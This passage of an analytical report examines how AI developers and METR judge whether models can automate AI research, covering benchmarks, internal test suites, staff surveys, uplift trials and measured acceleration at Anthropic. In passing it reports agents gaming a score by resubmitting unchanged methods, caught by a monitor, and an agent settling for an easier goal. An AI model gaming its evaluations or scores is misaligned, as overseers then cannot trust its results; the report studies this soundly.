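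Outsiders had much less notice for Critical. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that level and announced this the next day, so outsiders had no time to prepare before the claim lapsed. OpenAI confirmed the level 25 days after the announcement and released the model two days later.

On AISI's trends, cyber time horizons would have grown between 5 February and 7 August by a factor of 1.7 if they doubled every 8 months, or 2.4 if they doubled every 4.7 months. The High and Critical thresholds look further apart than that. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's strongest models went from solving nothing on CyScenarioBench to succeeding 59% of the time. Either the two thresholds are closer together in task length than their wording suggests, or the models exceeded the trend, as Mythos Preview had already done in April.

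The precaution in February makes the interval harder to interpret. If GPT-5.3-Codex was not at High, models reached that level after 5 February and went from High to Critical in less than the six months between OpenAI's announcements that it could not rule out each level. Estimates of the pace of progress based on those announcements would then be too low.

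## Tests on machine-learning research tasks

Developers have relied mostly on tests to support the claim that a model can't do the work of an AI laboratory, because showing that it can is harder than showing that it can hack a real company, which takes only one successful break-in. They give the model research-engineering tasks that take a person hours or days, such as making a training program run faster. They argue that a model that fails these tasks can't do the whole job, which includes them and harder ones.

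### Why failing counts for more than passing

In November 2025, Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below both of its critical levels for machine-learning research because the model scored low on a benchmark of research tasks. Google accepted that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, but reasoned that a model with low scores on even this part was unlikely to speed up AI progress much. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated failure on one suite of research tasks as strong evidence that a model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, and a pass only as a reason for closer scrutiny.

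The hacking exercises in the cyber safety case have the same asymmetry, which can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance a new model can automate AI research. A model that can do so passes the test 95% of the time. A model that can't still passes 60% of the time, because the test covers only the easier part of the work. By Bayes' rule, a fail lowers the 10% to about 1.4%, while a pass raises it only to about 15%. A developer whose models start passing therefore learns little about whether they can automate research, but loses the evidence that had put the chance near 1%.

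A low score is better evidence that a model can't fully automate research than that it can't speed research up, because the model might do thousands of small jobs cheaply while failing at the hard ones. A low score can also reflect prompts that don't suit the model. On Anthropic's suite, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, below the 0.440 of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. Both scores were well under the threshold of 0.6, so better prompts probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion, though it would have been doubtful if the scores had been closer to the threshold.

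### Public benchmarks

Google's benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks that each take a person several hours. Evaluators score each result against a human expert's solution. Wijk and colleagues, who introduced RE-Bench in 2024, compared agents with experts who had the same amount of time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total across several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents worked much faster but gained less from extra time. A claim that a model lacks a capability is therefore more convincing if it rests on the longest time budget, which is also closest to a real project.

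Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 32 hours per task, divided into 16 attempts of two hours, and on most tasks counted only the best attempt. It left out two of the seven tasks because they needed internet access. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the remaining tasks and about the same on the other three, but its overall score was substantially below Google's alert threshold. Counting the best of 16 attempts favours the model, which makes the low score more convincing. However, the two-hour limit could have hidden an ability to make steady progress over a whole day.

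Scores on other public benchmarks have risen quickly. MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the best predictive model. An agent succeeds if its entry would have won a medal against the human competitors. Anthropic co-founder Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce a paper's results by running its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. One of the benchmark's creators then declared it solved.

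PaperBench is harder, because the agent has to write the code for a published paper itself, run the experiments and reproduce the findings. In the original 2025 study, people with machine-learning PhDs scored about 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored about 27%. The Chinese developer Qwen reports a much higher score of 93.0% for its model Qwen3.8-Max. But Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARE-bench* that this score is for a variant called Code-Dev, which assesses the code without checking that it runs or reproduces the paper's results. It therefore can't be compared with the human score.

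Agents were still well behind people on PostTrainBench in April 2026. In this test, an agent tries to improve the benchmark scores of a small open model that has had only its initial training. The human baseline is the finished version released by the model's developer. Clark puts the human-made versions at 51% and the best agents at 25% to 28%.

### The developers' own suites

Public benchmarks can leak into training data, and most don't closely resemble a particular company's work. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore built their own tests, some based on their researchers' past projects.

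Anthropic's threshold in May 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Claude Opus 4 failed most of the tests for this by a wide margin. The compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed 64% of the basic checks and 9% of the advanced ones, and the threshold was 90%. It did much better at optimising kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip. In its best run, it made the starting code about 73 times as fast, but it stayed below the threshold on the hardest version of the task.

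Anthropic used one test, which asked models to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, to rule out a lower level of ability, that of completing two- to eight-hour software tasks autonomously. The threshold was success in 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials (33%), and Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out.

The same thing soon happened to a test that was closer to AI research. Anthropic's training-code task gives the model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Anthropic set its threshold at a fourfold speed-up, which it expects would take a skilled person four to eight hours. Clark collected the average results for successive Claude models. The last column of the table converts each speed-up into the share of the original running time eliminated.

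| Who did the task | Date | Speed-up | Running time eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, 4 to 8 hours | | 4 times | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3 times | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times | 97% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times | 98% |

The speed-up more than tripled between November and April, but the same progress looks much smaller as a change in running time, which fell from 6% of the original to 2%. Neither figure shows how much faster AI research has become, because the starting code had plenty of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already optimised the programs that train frontier models. A person with more than eight hours might also have sped the code up by well over four times.

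The 52-fold result still means that the test can no longer rule out the capability. By April 2026, the average speed-up was 13 times the threshold. The task has no natural maximum, so Anthropic can still use it to compare models. But the claim that models lack the capability now has to rest on tasks they still fail or on other evidence, such as staff surveys and measurements of how fast research is moving.

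The claim arguably lost this support earlier, by May 2025. Anthropic compared the threshold of four with the average speedup over several runs. Opus 4's average was below the threshold, but its fastest run was above it. The fastest run is the better guide to what a laboratory would gain, because a laboratory can run the model many times and keep the fastest program that still works.

Anthropic's 2026 threshold is a model that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of progress, whereas the earlier threshold was replacing one entry-level researcher. Failing the 2025 tasks would still be strong evidence that a model can't replace the whole staff, but passing them is very weak evidence that it can. Anthropic can therefore still claim that a model which saturates the old tests is below the new threshold, but those tests no longer support the claim.

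OpenAI replaced its tests for a similar reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, explains that one of the older tests was close to saturation, and that another contained problems nobody could have solved under the test conditions. The second flaw is more dangerous to an inability claim, because unsolvable problems hold the score down however capable the model is. OpenAI's new suite has five parts:

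- In the debugging test, models look for 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Six further tasks ask whether a model can rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI had found in its experiments.
- In the kernel test, models write and optimise code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- In the NanoGPT test, models speed up the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The best human solution eliminates 72.38% of the running time, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast.
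- A shortened PostTrainBench gives models five hours instead of ten.
- A revised MLE-bench has 72 problems, some of them from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI ranks each entry against strong solutions that it generated with extra computing power, so the score no longer compares models with people.

OpenAI concluded that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its High level for AI self-improvement. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, did well on kernels and improved substantially at small-scale training, but fixed only some of the difficult bugs. On PostTrainBench, it often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI also argued that the NanoGPT test is too small for a good score to demonstrate that a model could design and run training at frontier scale. This limitation is not evidence that the model lacks that ability.

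These tests are also more relevant to High than to Critical, the level above it. To reach High, a model only has to provide the help a mid-career research engineer would, and such an engineer doesn't have to choose the research questions. Much of that engineer's work is fixing bugs, writing kernels and tuning training runs. Good results on this suite would therefore come close to showing that a model is at High, but its developer could still argue that it is below Critical by citing what the suite doesn't test.

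### Research questions with no score to optimise

These suites leave out parts of research such as deciding what to try, what would count as an answer and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked people who wrote the paper to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers knew the problem extremely well.

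The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about describing and controlling the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have drifted from what it was built for. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to graphics processors.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only for matters such as a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

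The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents went wrong when pursuing them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Its reviewer objected that a few failed attempts can't establish this.

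Neither agent made good use of criticism. An AI reviewer read their drafts over fifteen rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Better software around the model might fix some of these failures, such as the unspent budget. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent had the opposite problem, spending the $3,000 budget in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were too small to support its conclusions, and it contributed nothing new. The results are therefore less likely to be due to one particular model or the software around it.

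Two papers are very little evidence for a general claim of inability. An agent that succeeded on half of all such projects would fail both a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The scores were far from borderline, though, and METR's staff reached a similar verdict in November, when they found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

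ARE-bench, a larger test by Lin and colleagues from November 2026, uses 75 requests that researchers had made to AI agents during their own projects, complete with unfinished files, outdated drafts and earlier decisions that still applied. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol met every requirement on 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 56.9%, while the other five models stayed below 40%. Three of those five would have passed about 69% of the tasks if the test had checked only the requested output and general good practice. Their scores fell to between 28% and 40% when it also checked whether the agent had respected the project's history and existing files.

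In one of these tasks, an agent had to repair a failed training run. Two attempts restarted the training, but one changed parts of the method the project was supposed to follow. Both would have passed a test that checked only whether the program ran. Designing studies and running experiments were among the three hardest stages for every model. A person chose each request, so even an agent that passed all 75 tasks would not have shown that it could decide what the project should do next.

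### The same model with a score to optimise

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better in a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published the same month as the one by Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers asked it to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

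Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the small model for about half an hour, and receive a score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that improved two benchmarks by 50% and 40% would therefore score zero if it didn't improve the third. A method also had to preserve the model's general abilities, and the agents never saw the benchmark questions.

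The best-ranked method for each of the ten behaviours reduced that behaviour on another benchmark, which the agents hadn't optimised for. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

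Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people, but they don't treat the comparison as direct. They asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours, and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the researchers submitted each idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The long search suggests that the agents won by trying many methods rather than by having better first ideas.

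The agents could also try many things cheaply. At the study's figure of $4 per agent per hour, five agents cost about $130 in model usage over 6.4 hours, not counting graphics processors. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference to their results.

In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is closer to AI building its own successor than any of the benchmarks are. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, and nobody measured other kinds of misbehaviour.

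### What the score replaces

Both main studies used Opus 4.8 as the agent, so a stronger model can't explain the difference in their results. Kirgis and colleagues gave it six days to produce a paper but no reliable way to tell whether it was making progress. In the study by Chen and colleagues, it could find out within about an hour whether an idea had worked. An agent that gets quick, trustworthy scores doesn't need good judgement about which idea to pursue, because it can try them all and keep the best. Its goal is also fixed, so it can't quietly settle for an easier one, as the agent in the detector study did.

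The agents relied on judgements that people had made in advance. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that researchers already knew how to measure, and validated the benchmarks before any agent started. Someone also had to know that several different benchmarks were necessary, because when the agents optimised a single one, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

For many research problems, nobody knows how to build such a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true of important parts of alignment research, and that AI systems working on them could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. This would also make it hard to tell when developers could no longer claim their models were incapable of automating AI research. Everyone can see when a model passes a benchmark,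 but reviewers judging its work on an open question might accept flawed work, or reject good work because it differs from their own.

If AI progress needs little of the judgement that models lack, that lack offers little protection. Clark argues that the field advances mostly by making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. If he is right, a model could fail the test that Kirgis and colleagues set and still automate most of AI development. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the skills they measured may not be essential to automating AI research. Clark thinks it is unclear how much of research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate.

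Judgement could also improve quickly if developers found a way to score it. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected every draft, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything. Testing it on a mixture of strong and weak papers would cost much less than another six-day run, and would give some warning if developers were about to become able to score open-ended research.

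## Evidence from AI use inside the companies

Developers can also watch what their models contribute to the work of building new ones. By 2026 they had to, because models had passed so many research-task tests that few failing scores remained to support the claim that models couldn't automate AI research. *wunan's shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic who noted that all the AI research tests in one Anthropic system card were close to saturation and thought they provided very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. The developers had also defined some of their thresholds by the pace of AI progress, which no test of a single model can measure.

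Watching models do real work removes the need to guess how well a sample task represents the job. The main drawback is that only the company has the data. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET. Outsiders therefore learn late, if at all, about the models that are speeding up research.

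### Anthropic's staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based this claim partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it.

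METR objected that too few people had answered the survey, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had framed the questions badly. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative.

A single answer can change the result of a small survey. If 20 researchers in a hypothetical survey all say the model can't automate their work, up to 14% of all researchers might still disagree, at 95% confidence. If only 19 had answered, and the twentieth would have said the model can, the limit would rise to 22%. Even a correct count would only measure opinion, and colleagues who use the same model in the same office may all make the same mistake.

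METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up work before fully automating it. If a model did 60% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would finish 2.5 times as fast (1 / 0.4), even though the model couldn't completely replace anyone. Evidence that a model can't do the whole job therefore doesn't address much of the danger. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max avoided this gap by making a claim about a tenfold speed-up.

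METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also had non-public information. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shared five passages missing from the public version of another report.

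Anthropic's claim was therefore probably true but poorly supported. Opus 4.6 was far enough below the threshold that a weak method gave the right answer, but the same survey might well have given that answer for a model much closer to the threshold. The evidence that convinced METR also came too late to inform the original decision. Public reports can't help a developer decide whether to release a model, and they may never exist for a model that stays inside the company.

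METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answer options, along with other evidence that would reveal an acceleration earlier. By then, several companies were publishing figures on how much of their work AI was doing.

### How much of the work models do

The simplest of these figures is the share of code that models write. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures that put AI's share of Google's new code at half. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. Anthropic's contributors were also each merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

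Merged code is a better measure than generated code, because a person or a program has accepted it. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a translated list of its research notes, reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. But merged code still includes trivial changes and needlessly long programs. A model that writes a program to someone else's design also gets credit for every line, although the design may have been the difficult part.

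Anthropic publishes an index that tries to measure responsibility for the work instead. The company estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) also uses the term. It breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "Leads", it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. AI works with little or no human involvement only at level 5.

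Some of the large rise to 26% in six months could come from where the threshold for leading a task was set. If Claude was just short of leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all into the higher category. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. The index doesn't measure speed. If people no longer spent any time on that 26% but everything else took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people still supervise what it does.

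In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. They had also stepped in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. In October, OpenAI put its agents' success rate on tasks of that length at 35%. If that rate includes tasks on which people helped, and they helped as often as before, the agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks on their own.

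This is still some way from automating OpenAI's research, but it is harder to say how far it is from the company's High level, which requires only the help that a mid-career research engineer would give. Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that agents were 80% reliable only on research tasks of about 16 minutes, which suggests that they were still poor substitutes for such an engineer on longer work. But if an agent's work is quick to check, it can help a laboratory a lot even if it often fails.

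### From more code to faster progress

As an invented example, suppose a research project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 30 days writing code, 30 choosing experiments and interpreting results, and 40 waiting for experiments to run. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly, it saves 24 days, so the project takes 76 days and goes 1.32 times as fast.

More generally, if coding takes a share *c* of the time, AI writes a share *a* of the code instantly, and checking its code adds a share *r*, then

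speed-up = 1 / (1 − *ca* + *r*)

If checking adds ten days in the example, the speed-up falls to 1.16. Even if AI writes all the code and none of it needs checking, the project still takes 70 days and the speed-up is only 1.43. To speed up the project further, the company needs AI that can also choose experiments and interpret results, or more computing power so that experiments finish sooner.

Researchers can start another project while an experiment runs, but that project's experiments need computing power too. Once all the company's chips are busy, writing code faster mainly lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run.

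METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold increase in merged code nevertheless implies a large speed-up. If other work is a strict bottleneck, so that each unit of research needs fixed amounts of code and everything else, then faster coding can't increase the amount of code very much. For example, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only let them do twice as much of everything, including code. An eightfold increase would then be impossible unless researchers were producing code they didn't need.

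In a less rigid model, more code can partly substitute for other work. If research output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of one half, then eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the research. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under all the standard economic models he considers.

Kwa assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line written before 2025, and that AI code is no more verbose. If AI used twice as many lines for the same purpose, the useful increase would be fourfold, and the model above would give exactly a doubling. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

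AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' productivity, so even a correct estimate of productivity wouldn't be enough to determine its pace. If labour and computing power had equal weight in the same kind of model, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace without extra computing power. If computing power were a strict bottleneck, no gain in their productivity would be enough.

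### Uplift trials and self-reports

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps someone is to randomize when they may use it. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

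The true gains were probably larger than the follow-up suggests. Some developers declined to take part, or left out particular tasks, because they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to work without it. Trials lose more of these developers and tasks as the tools improve. Other developers now run several agents at once, so the time from the start to the end of one task is a poor measure of the work involved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial "unreliable" for these reasons.

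Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own judgement. METR (2026) asked technical workers to estimate in three ways how much AI had increased the value of what they produced around March 2026, and also asked how much they would have to be paid to give the tools up. METR's *Featured Research* reports that the median estimated increase among 349 workers was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

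Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. In the table, a value above 1 means that people were faster or produced more with AI.

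| Evidence | How obtained | Individual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers, early 2025 | Randomised trial | 0.84 times (95% interval 0.72 to 0.98) |
| The same developers, follow-up | Randomised trial | 1.22 times (0.92 to 1.61) |
| New recruits, follow-up | Randomised trial | 1.04 times (0.92 to 1.18) |
| 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Survey, value of work | Median 1.4 to 2 times |
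| Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | Informal poll | About 6 times |
| Anthropic staff using its best internal model, October 2026 | Informal poll | About 12 times |

The trials cover older models and different people, so the gap between 1.2 and 12 doesn't measure how much Anthropic's staff exaggerate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR still considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide gains. People may also count work they would not have done without AI. A researcher who needed one chart and got ten from an assistant is not ten times as close to a result.

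METR has since tried an experiment in which nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot described on 30 November 2026, METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run as fast as possible. Setting the task in advance stops participants from holding back the tasks on which AI helps most. But the design measures only how much better one model is than another. The task also has a clear score, so the experiment leaves out the kind of research on which agents have done worst.

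### Measuring a doubling in the pace of progress

Anthropic's second test for its automated-research threshold looks at how quickly models improve, which avoids the question of individual productivity. Anthropic meets it once it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the change. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues. This should exclude a single jump with no further acceleration after it.

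To apply the test, Anthropic needs a scale on which equal steps mean roughly equal progress. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. An analyst can plot this number for successive models, fit one line to the scores from before the suspected acceleration and another to those from after it, and divide the second slope by the first.

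Measuring from an unusually slow period overstates the acceleration. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year recently, progress appears 1.9 times as fast, but if the normal rate was 12 points, it is only about 1.6 times as fast. This is a concern for Anthropic's index because METR thinks growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by also requiring a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made without significant AI help.

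The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR later estimated 1.9 because it could include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. Outsiders therefore can't run Anthropic's test properly even if they know the formula.

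The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement at work that requires judgement. It also lags behind the research itself. A model that appears in November reflects months of earlier work, and analysts need several such models to tell a steeper slope from one unusually good result.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its 2026 method for assessing acceleration, METR goes beyond fitting slopes and examines whether a company's models are improving faster than before, how much of the change comes from using AI in research, and whether any bottleneck will prevent further acceleration. METR applied the method at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

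Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, records of AI spending, internal documents on autonomous research and about 15 interviews with key staff. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and computing credits.

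On the index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of about 2 also draws on other evidence and has a wider range. Both ranges extend well below and well above Anthropic's threshold of 2.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Applied to the 1.9 estimate, this would mean that AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and that without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

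The 80% figure is much weaker evidence than the slope. METR calls it very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Readers have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports the estimate, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi reports that METR's researchers had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations produced the finding.

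Most of the acceleration came from people working with AI, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The pace of Anthropic's progress could therefore double while its models still couldn't run a research project alone. Anthropic had overlooked this possibility in its February report.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he defended the redactions. He argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

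Governments could get some of this information without publishing it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation, several of which they suggest companies could report in confidence. These include how companies divide their computing power, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert the research process, and capital's share of research spending. Capital's share should rise if a company spends more on computing power for AI workers and relatively less on human ones. It could also rise because training runs have become more expensive, so it is useful mainly alongside staff numbers and records of how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues say no single measure tracks automation perfectly.

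### Whether faster research feeds on itself

A doubling in pace is worrying mainly because it could lead to further acceleration. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. But the remaining improvements may get harder to find, and whether the process speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose that each doubling of AI capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next doubling requires 1.25 times as much research. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 10 (12 × 1.25 / 1.5) and the one after that takes 8.3. If the two numbers are swapped, the next doubling takes 14.4 months, and progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research. Observers who see a single acceleration can't tell which path a company is on.

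Economists can try to estimate both effects. In July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote a research note for METR about a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. In August, Cunningham and Rush instead examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery. Anyone can read these records, unlike the evidence from Anthropic, but they leave out discoveries that companies keep secret.

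At Anthropic, METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power for training and experiments. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it wasn't confident in its conclusion that none would stop progress over the following 12 months. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. A bottleneck may not appear until other work has sped up, like the queue for chips in the earlier example.

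### How Anthropic's claim changed

In its August risk report, Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

METR examined both the public report and a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also said the public report understated the acceleration, which it calculated as a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

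The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless because the uncertainty in such estimates is much larger. Anthropic may have been literally correct that acceleration was below 2, but it did not say how close the estimate was. Its statement also did little to justify a claim that needs a margin for error. METR and Anthropic agreed about the immediate danger but disagreed about where the evidence fell relative to a threshold. METR calls it an "early warning threshold", which suggests that crossing it should prompt preparations before a catastrophe becomes likely.

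Anthropic changed its position in the documents for its share offering. In the original filing, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models.

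The day before, Anthropic had said in its card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also said the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. Zinner argues that both documents can be right, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the future pace of the company's research.

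Anthropic therefore no longer claims that its AI research as a whole remains below the threshold, but it still claims that its current models can't replace its researchers. Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, whereas OpenAI's determination for GPT-5.3-Codex was a precaution taken because OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had met its threshold.

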